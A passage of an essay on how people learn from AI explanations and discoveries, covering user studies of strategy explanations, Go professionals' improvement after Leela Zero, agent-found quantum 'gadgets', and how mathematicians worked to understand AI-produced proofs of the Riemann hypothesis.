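To see whether LENS's explanations helped people, Ai and colleagues recruited 100 participants online. They excluded 17 who took more than a minute per question on average, leaving 58 who had seen the explanations and 25 who had studied without them. Everyone practised on circuits and got feedback. Those given explanations also saw extra highlighting and the sizes of the groups that a test would produce.

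Everyone then answered 15 questions without explanations. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The best strategy is the same in all three, so the last ten questions tested whether people could apply what they had learned to a new setting. The explanations made no significant difference to the scores for circuits (p = 0.13), pipes (p = 0.47) or lists (p = 0.15).

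The two groups combined did clearly better than random guessing. Ai and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough to learn from practice, that the explanations overloaded people, or both. Overload is plausible because the explanation of how to choose a test was more than 200 words long. It could have been shortened to "pick the test that splits the suspects most evenly".

Two other reasons come from the design. Before the test, both groups saw a worked example that named the two best tests in a circuit and explained why they were best, so the comparison group also got an explanation of the strategy, and that explanation was short.

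One of LENS's explanations also appears to be wrong. According to this explanation, gates powered both by the test point and by other sources could still be faulty after a successful test. But under the study's rules, if the bulb lights, every gate after the test point must be working. The researchers had checked the explanation by hand and judged that it described the strategy correctly.

The comparison group had only 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It shows that these explanations added little to good teaching material, but it doesn't show whether better explanations would help.

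### Flowcharts for planning

Another way to keep an explanation short is to leave out part of the strategy. In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) did this for a route-planning game.

A monkey climbs a tree in three steps, along one of six paths. Each of the 12 places it could visit hides a reward or a penalty. Before the monkey sets off, the player can uncover any of them for 1 point each. The player's strategy for choosing which places to check and when to stop is a policy whose actions are planning steps. Its return is the monkey's reward minus 1 point for each place uncovered.

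Researchers can search for such strategies with reinforcement learning. This game is small enough that Skirzyński and colleagues could calculate the best strategy exactly. They then used their program, AI-Interpret, to simplify it:

1. AI-Interpret records the strategy's decisions in 64 rounds and describes each one using a vocabulary of 14,206 yes-or-no statements, such as whether a place is among the furthest still covered.
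2. It groups similar decisions into clusters.
3. It looks for a short logical rule that accounts for all the clusters and earns at least about 70% of the strategy's return.
4. If it finds none, it discards the cluster that is hardest to describe and tries again.

The researchers turned the resulting rules into flowcharts by hand. On a set of 12 test problems, AI-Interpret kept an average of 59% of the recorded decisions, but its rules earned 87% of the best possible return. It found a rule in all 120 runs, whereas the older method it builds on, which tries to account for every decision, found one in only 26. With the hard-to-fit decisions left out, the rule describes the original strategy less completely, but that matters little to someone who only wants to play well.

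Skirzyński and colleagues tested the flowcharts in three versions of the game. In one, the largest rewards and penalties are at the ends of the paths, and the flowchart's advice is to uncover the ends until a reward of 48 turns up, then stop. In another, the largest are at the first step. In the third, they are equally large everywhere, which requires a more complicated flowchart. The scores for people are medians:

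| Largest rewards and penalties | People without flowchart | People with flowchart | Flowchart followed exactly | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the ends | 33.25 | 36.80 | 39.17 | 39.97 |
| At the first step | 22.85 | 24.45 | 28.47 | 30.14 |
| Equal everywhere | 4.00 | 6.20 | 7.03 | 9.33 |

Each experiment included between 119 and 157 people. The gains were significant when the largest rewards were at the ends and when rewards were equal everywhere, but not when the largest rewards were at the first step (p = 0.14). People tend to check the nearest places first anyway, so the flowchart could help less in that case.

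A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared the flowcharts with feedback. After each round, people without a flowchart found out whether the monkey's first move had been the best, and had to wait if it hadn't. The median score across the three versions was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. Again, the flowcharts made no significant difference when the largest rewards were at the first step.

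Skirzyński and colleagues treat this feedback as typical of how people learn skills, but it was a poor way to teach this game. It showed players which way the monkey should have gone, not which places they should have uncovered, so a player who had planned sensibly could still get negative feedback because of an unlucky hidden reward.

A more important limitation of all four experiments as tests of learning is that people could use the flowcharts during the test. The experiments therefore measured how well people play with help, whereas Michie's standard requires people to do better once the explanation is gone. Nobody knows whether these players would have kept their advantage without the chart, or could have applied its strategy to a different game. That may not matter for a doctor who can consult a chart on the wall when making a decision. The groups also had different incentives, since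 people with flowcharts earned a bonus for following them and the others earned one for a high score.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from AI, and they play their official games without it. Go is a board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Players could study its moves but had to guess the reasons for them.

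The open-source program Leela Zero, released in October 2017, let players examine any position. As Shin, Kim and Kim (2020) explain in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, it and similar programs showed the moves they had evaluated, the chance of winning after each one, and the moves they predicted would follow.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the time between these events to ask what players had learned from. They collected 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. For every move, they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position and calculated

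Δ = V(position after the AI's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If Leela Zero's move would give the player a 55% chance and the player's own move gives 51%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap was 3.52 points.

The gap narrowed only slightly after AlphaGo's victory but much more after Leela Zero's release. Nearly all the improvement was in each player's first 50 moves, with no visible change from move 51 to move 140.

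The researchers used players doing South Korea's compulsory military service as a comparison group. These players had little access to Go programs for at least six months. Their gap stayed roughly the same, while the other players' gap shrank. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning rather than from its moves alone.

Since the measure relies on Leela Zero's evaluations, players might have scored better merely by copying the moves it favors. A case of cheating gives some reassurance that the measure reflects good play. A 13-year-old professional admitted using an AI program in an online match in 2020, and her average gap in that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other games.

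Later work with other data also found gains. Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a different program, KataGo, to judge more than 5.8 million moves dating back to 1950. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and found that professionals made fewer and smaller mistakes, especially early in the game. Younger players and those in countries with more exposure to AI improved more.

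### Did the players memorise the moves?

We would expect players' openings to improve if they had simply memorised the moves the AI plays most often. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways in their study of games since 1950.

About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded them. Moves that players made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line also improved, even though a memorised sequence would no longer apply there. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21 the sequence in 99% of games had never occurred before in the records.

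The researchers also looked at the first move that made each game unlike any earlier one. After AI arrived, these novel moves came earlier in the game. Their quality rose by 1.11 points on the researchers' index, compared with 0.60 for familiar moves. Novel moves were still slightly worse on average, but the gap had shrunk from 0.61 points to 0.09.

This rules out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players repeat whole sequences, but players could still memorise smaller patterns. A player can learn a good pattern for one corner of the board and use it in an otherwise new game. Such a player would make better moves that don't always match KataGo's, in positions nobody had seen before.

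### What the record cannot separate

Besides showing its reasoning, Leela Zero let players analyse any position, including their own mistakes, as often as they liked, whereas they could watch AlphaGo only in the games that its makers chose to show. They could also practise against Leela Zero, which was stronger than any human. Analysing positions or practising in this way could have improved their play even if the program had shown only its moves.

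The comparison with soldiers doesn't solve this problem, because AI wasn't the only thing soldiers lacked. They could play in at most one tournament a month and had little contact with other professionals, with whom players usually discuss new ideas. There were also few soldiers, so their monthly averages are less certain. The comparison does make it unlikely that the improvement was due to something that affected all players equally, such as a drift in how Leela Zero rates newer styles of play.

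The timing also makes the cause of the improvement uncertain. Leela Zero was released only 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, so some of the later improvement may have come from players who had spent those months working out what AlphaGo was doing.

The word "reasoning" also overstates what Leela Zero displays. Its winning chance and expected line of play show what the program predicts will happen, but the player has to work out why. This is similar to the methods that forecast an agent's future rewards, with the great advantage that a player can try another move and see how the forecast changes. Professionals know enough about Go to find the reasons themselves, as a chess grandmaster did for one of AlphaZero's moves, but a beginner might learn nothing from the display.

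To separate some of these causes, researchers could have players of similar strength study the same positions for the same length of time, randomly assigned to three groups. The first group would see only the program's moves, the second would also see its winning chances and expected lines, and the third would see all of this plus reasons in words. All the players would then play new games without the program. Comparing the first two groups would test the conclusion that Shin and colleagues drew from the Korean records. Comparing the last two would show whether reasons in words help players more than winning chances and expected lines alone.

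## Understanding AI results in physics and mathematics

Physicists and mathematicians, like professional Go players, now have to work out for themselves the reasons behind what AI systems have found, including experiments, proofs and algorithms. They explained some of these results within weeks. Others are correct, but nobody can yet say why they work.

### Recurring subroutines in quantum experiments

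A quantum optics experiment sends light through a series of components, such as mirrors and beam splitters. *Active learning machine learns to create new quantum experiments* (2017) treats designing such an experiment as a reinforcement-learning problem, in which an agent chooses components for a simulated optical table. The agent's reward depends on the entanglement of the resulting quantum state, according to the review *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020). Over time the agent found more interesting states. It also learned to simplify its experiments, which an earlier program called Melvin could do only because its programmers had written that step in.

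A similar agent later found a design for a quantum repeater, a device for sending quantum information over long distances. The design outperforms the best previously known one in realistic, asymmetrical conditions. But the review left open what new ideas physicists could extract from such an agent's solutions.

Trenkwalder and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Gadget Discovery in Science*, looked for ideas in the steps that an agent repeats. Their method has three stages:

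1. A reinforcement-learning agent works on a task, which produces a record of its action sequences.
2. A mining algorithm searches the record for compact sequences that the agent uses often. The researchers call these *gadgets*.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar gadgets together.

Agostinelli and colleagues did something similar on a smaller scale when they counted runs of three turns in DeepCubeA's solutions. The method requires only a record of actions, so it works for any agent, even one whose network people can't interpret.

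The researchers tried it on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent designed optics experiments that entangle several particles, each with more than two levels. Some of its gadgets were modern interferometers, which split light and recombine it. In the other task, the agent built circuits for a quantum computer, and its gadgets included quantum teleportation, which uses entanglement to transfer the state of one qubit to another.

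People had to supply those names, because the algorithms produce unlabelled groups of action sequences, and only somebody who already knows what teleportation is can recognise it in a list of operations. The gadgets show physicists how the agent solves its task, but these examples taught them no new physics. Frequency is also weak evidence of importance, since an agent may repeat a sequence that doesn't help it. To test a gadget, researchers could prevent the agent from using it and see whether its designs get worse.

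*Automated Discovery of Gadgets in Quantum Circuits for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another use for gadgets, as ready-made actions for agents. Adding families of gadgets to the basic operations made the agents much better at discovering circuits, including ones for correcting errors in quantum computers. This is better evidence that gadgets are useful. It also means that a machine can benefit from them without any person understanding them.

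### Detectors that physicists had to decode

Many of the best-known computer-designed experiments came from methods other than reinforcement learning. In *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2025) used a program called Urania to redesign detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space-time from events such as black-hole mergers. Urania gradually adjusts the settings of a large layout of lasers, mirrors and other parts to improve the layout's simulated sensitivity. The best designs would let astronomers observe up to 50 times the volume of the universe that they could with the best human designs, but so far they exist only in simulation.

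Urania uses numerical optimisation to improve a design directly and doesn't learn a policy for making designs, so physicists have only the design to explain. The same is true of Theseus, which prunes graphs of quantum experiments. Melvin searched through combinations of components.

Urania's designs should be easier to study than a neural network. Every part is a familiar object that obeys known laws, and anyone with the simulation can remove a mirror and see what changes. The designs are still hard to understand because their many parts affect one another. The 2025 Quanta Magazine article *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* describes an early design that added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before leaving the instrument. The physicists took months to work out why the ring helped. It reduced quantum noise using a method that Russian theorists had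 worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

As with the high-pressure ammonia, the computer produced a surprising result and people explained it with an idea that experts already had. Krenn worries about solutions that physicists cannot follow, and thinks it is people's job to understand what the machine has done. His group has published 50 of the best detector designs so that others can help.

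### Two theorems about prime numbers

Mathematicians had to do the same kind of work on a much larger scale in autumn 2026, after AI systems proved two results about the zeta function. For numbers s whose real part is greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to other complex numbers by a standard method. The values of s at which the extended function equals 0 are called its zeros, and the important ones have real parts between 0 and 1. These zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x can differ from a smooth estimate. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error is at most roughly x<sup>θ</sup>.

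The *Riemann hypothesis*, proposed in 1859, states that all these zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* states only that their real parts stay below some limit less than 1. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> primes up to 10<sup>24</sup>. A limit of 7/8 guarantees that the estimate is off by no more than about 10<sup>21</sup>, while the full hypothesis reduces this bound to about 10<sup>12</sup>.

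OpenAI released proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, with limits of 7/8 and 11/12. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he found with Claude, the company's language model.

The full proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. It came as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof a day later, after confirming that the code compiles, that it proves the correct statement, and that several independently written checkers accept it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found that the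 theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Public accounts give little detail about how the companies trained the models. *A conditional bound $\Lambda\le0.13963$ for the de Bruijn--Newman constant* (2026) attributes OpenAI's manuscripts to "an internal model", and descriptions of the later proof name Claude but don't explain how it was trained. AI companies commonly use reinforcement learning to improve how language models reason, so it probably played a part in both, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. Understanding a proof is also different from understanding the policy that produced it, since a mathematician could follow every line of the Riemann proof without learning how Claude thought of it.

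### What experts found in OpenAI's proof

Number theorists understood OpenAI's proof fairly quickly. On 19 October, 13 days after its release, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had "unpacked" it. The proof connects known concepts in a way nobody had noticed, though mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

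Dunn was in a good position to judge, because the proof uses techniques he had developed with Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University for a different problem. In Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, he calls seeing their tools in the proof "unexpected". The model made the connection, and the people who built the tools could then help explain it to others. On 23 October they were still working on it. Dunn believed the version with the limit of 11/12 was correct, but was trying to find out what makes the arguments work and how far the method can go.

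The proof ends with a familiar kind of argument. Mathematicians construct a function that would become infinite at a certain point if the zeta function had a zero too far to the right. The hard part is proving that a related sum grows too slowly for this to happen, which rules out such a zero. An exponent slightly below 1 is enough. In *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), a variant from November, the sum up to X grows no faster than roughly X<sup>599/600</sup>.

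Other papers soon extended the result:

- *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps OpenAI's main formulas but varies parameters that the original had fixed, which lowers the limit below 7/8. One part of the paper feeds each new bound back into the argument to get a better one.
- Thorner (2026), in *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, gives a limit of 1 − 1/6000 for the zeta functions of all number fields, which are extensions of the ordinary fractions. It follows the strategy of recent work on another problem, Artin's primitive root conjecture.

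AI helped with all of these extensions, so they don't show that people can apply the principle without the computer, which Krenn and colleagues require for understanding. OpenAI's Codex assisted with the improved limits, and AxiomProver, a theorem-proving system, generated Thorner's proofs. For the November variant, the author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the initial proof, and the author then improved it, which leaves open how much the author could have done alone.

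A mathematician can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. The paper on the de Bruijn–Newman constant assumes OpenAI's limit of 7/8 and explicitly does not examine the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when this constant is at most 0, and the paper lowers the best upper bound from 0.2 to 0.13963. Inserting 7/8 into an older theorem gives only 0.28125, so most of the work behind the new bound was the paper's own. A few weeks later, the proof of the full hypothesis established that the constant is exactly 0, because mathematicians had already shown that it cannot be negative. This made the new bound obsolete, although the paper's methods may still be useful.

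### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis came without a readable account. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge also expected most of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

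People guided this proof more closely than OpenAI's. According to a comparison by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Even so, Alpöge could not explain the proof. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in *After the heroes*, McBurnett, 2026). A person chose the direction and Claude supplied many of the steps, while in Agostinelli's exchange of plans for the Rubik's Cube, the person chooses the steps.

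Mathematicians began shortening and explaining the proof at once, with a great deal of help from AI:

| Account | Length | Who wrote it | What it leaves unexplained or unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof, 20 November | 17 million lines | Alpöge and Claude | Proves everything, explains nothing in words |
| Rubinstein's guide, 22 November | 265 pages | Claude, Codex and Gemini, directed by Rubinstein | Thirteen hypotheses |
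| Shortened Lean proof, 25 November | 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in a more readable edition | Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude | Proves everything, but is still code |
| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Claude, directed by Adriazola | Steps that it openly takes on trust |

These efforts soon made the outline clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide linked to the Lean code, divides the argument into three parts:

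1. **A ceiling on a sum over primes.** The proof takes a weighted sum over primes and their powers, subtracts its expected size, and shows that the remainder stays below roughly x<sup>1/2</sup> throughout certain long ranges of x. It limits only how far the remainder can rise, not how far it can fall.
2. **No zeros to the right of 1/2.** A zero with a larger real part would eventually push the remainder through the ceiling. This is a more delicate version of the last step in the quasi-Riemann proof.
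3. **No zeros to the left.** The zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2, so a zero on the left would require one on the right.

An expert can follow the second and third parts. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which uses chains of about √x *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Rubinstein's guide also stops at the first part. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The Lean code proves the inequality, so the gaps in the guide's explanation don't affect the theorem.

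First impressions suggest that the ceiling is so hard to explain because its proof draws on so much mathematics. Torres reports Terence Tao's impression that the proof uses much of the Langlands programme, a vast network of links between number theory and other mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought that it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The specialists who worked through OpenAI's proof recognised their own tools in it, but few people, if any, know all the fields combined in the proof of the ceiling.

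In late November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". By early December, mathematicians had learned the general shape of the proof, the fields it draws on and how much shorter it can be. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of them went to a talk about the proof in Cambridge on 1 December. The company Axiom had also extended the method to families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. But nobody had published a complete, human-readable account of the main estimate.

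### Readable accounts that don't match the proof

An AI-written guide to a proof, like an AI-written explanation of a policy, can sound right while describing something else. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, provides an example. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Torres, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), the Lean proof released with one of OpenAI's results does not correspond to the written proof, so Lean had checked a different argument from the one people were reading.

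Alpöge's release avoided this problem by having no written proof, but every guide written since could reintroduce it. Mathematicians have a good way to guard against it. The illustrated guide links each step to the Lean code, and its makers had some of the steps checked separately. This resembles FAX's tests of its claims about a policy, but Lean's results are certain. Lean can't check whether a guide emphasises the right steps, though, so a guide could be correct in every line and still fail to convey the main idea.

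A human attempt at the same problem shows that readability isn't enough either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument, though mathematicians could read it, rests on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself and so doesn't prove the theorem.

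### The spanning-tree algorithm

In another case from November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song explained an AI's ideas before publishing them. A *minimum spanning tree* is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cables needed to join a group of villages. The researchers found a deterministic algorithm, one that makes no random choices, for finding this tree in time that grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

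According to Scott Aaronson's blog post "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their role was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

Simplifying is a large part of explaining, as Theseus showed for quantum experiments. The shortened Lean proof keeps less than half a percent of the original's lines. For the spanning-tree algorithm, people decided what to keep, and researchers who had already worked through the ideas wrote the paper. This example suggests that people can still explain results they could not find, at least when the argument is small enough for a few of them to work through. It doesn't show whether the model could have explained the algorithm equally well by itself.

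### Does a proof have to give understanding?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to do its job. Mathematicians' proofs often contain gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. The usual explanation for why they still convince people is that someone could in principle turn each into a formal proof, with every step spelled out, which makes a formal proof look like the ideal. But De Toffoli and Duede point out that when people can understand a proof, they can check it for themselves and have a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word, whereas with 17 million lines of code they have to trust a program.

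The argument gives little reason to doubt the theorem. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the check, and two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false one. De Toffoli and Duede also acknowledge that mathematicians already trust one another's tools outside their own fields. The quotation marks around "proof" in their title therefore go too far. But they are right that the code alone doesn't give people the ideas that make the theorem true, and mathematicians usually want a proof as much for those ideas as for the answer.

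Tao accepts such results and wants mathematicians to change what they reward. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, with a readable proof about the flow of idealised fluids first and the Riemann proof last. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) had already called for less emphasis on proving something first and more on digesting proofs, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. In a passage that McBurnett quotes, Tao says the most valuable stage comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

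Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, makes a similar proposal in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026). He argues that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal of human understanding, and that they are a poor stand-in once machines can generate them without that understanding. He suggests giving academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as mathematicians have received credit for proving open problems.

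Others expect understanding to follow, though they disagree about how soon and who will provide it. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians explaining the new ideas in the Riemann proof, and Torres reports that Aaronson expects this to take years. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, whose essay McBurnett quotes, imagine AI agents turning a huge library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians as interpreters. (Etingof has also worked part-time as a consultant for Anthropic.) Tao calls AI's record on explanation so far "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones.

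The work on the Riemann proof supports both views. AI helped people shorten the proof and draft hundreds of pages about it within days, but the drafts don't explain the hardest part. Nobody has tested whether reading the drafts helps mathematicians understand the proof better, for instance by asking them which steps would fail under a weaker assumption.

Tao (2026) also gives a reason why understanding might not follow. In September, he wrote that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would have little direct use, since engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their simulations work. He thought much of the problem's value lay in the further progress that solving it could start, and he feared that an answer produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem as a source of that progress. OpenAI announced a solution five days later, as *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts.

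Once a famous problem is solved, ambitious researchers have less reason to spend years on it, and people often develop new methods during those years. Working to understand the solution could also produce new methods, but the mathematician William Thurston once described explaining and teaching as activities that earn no credit. Unless that changes, many of the people best able to explain the Riemann proof may work on something else.
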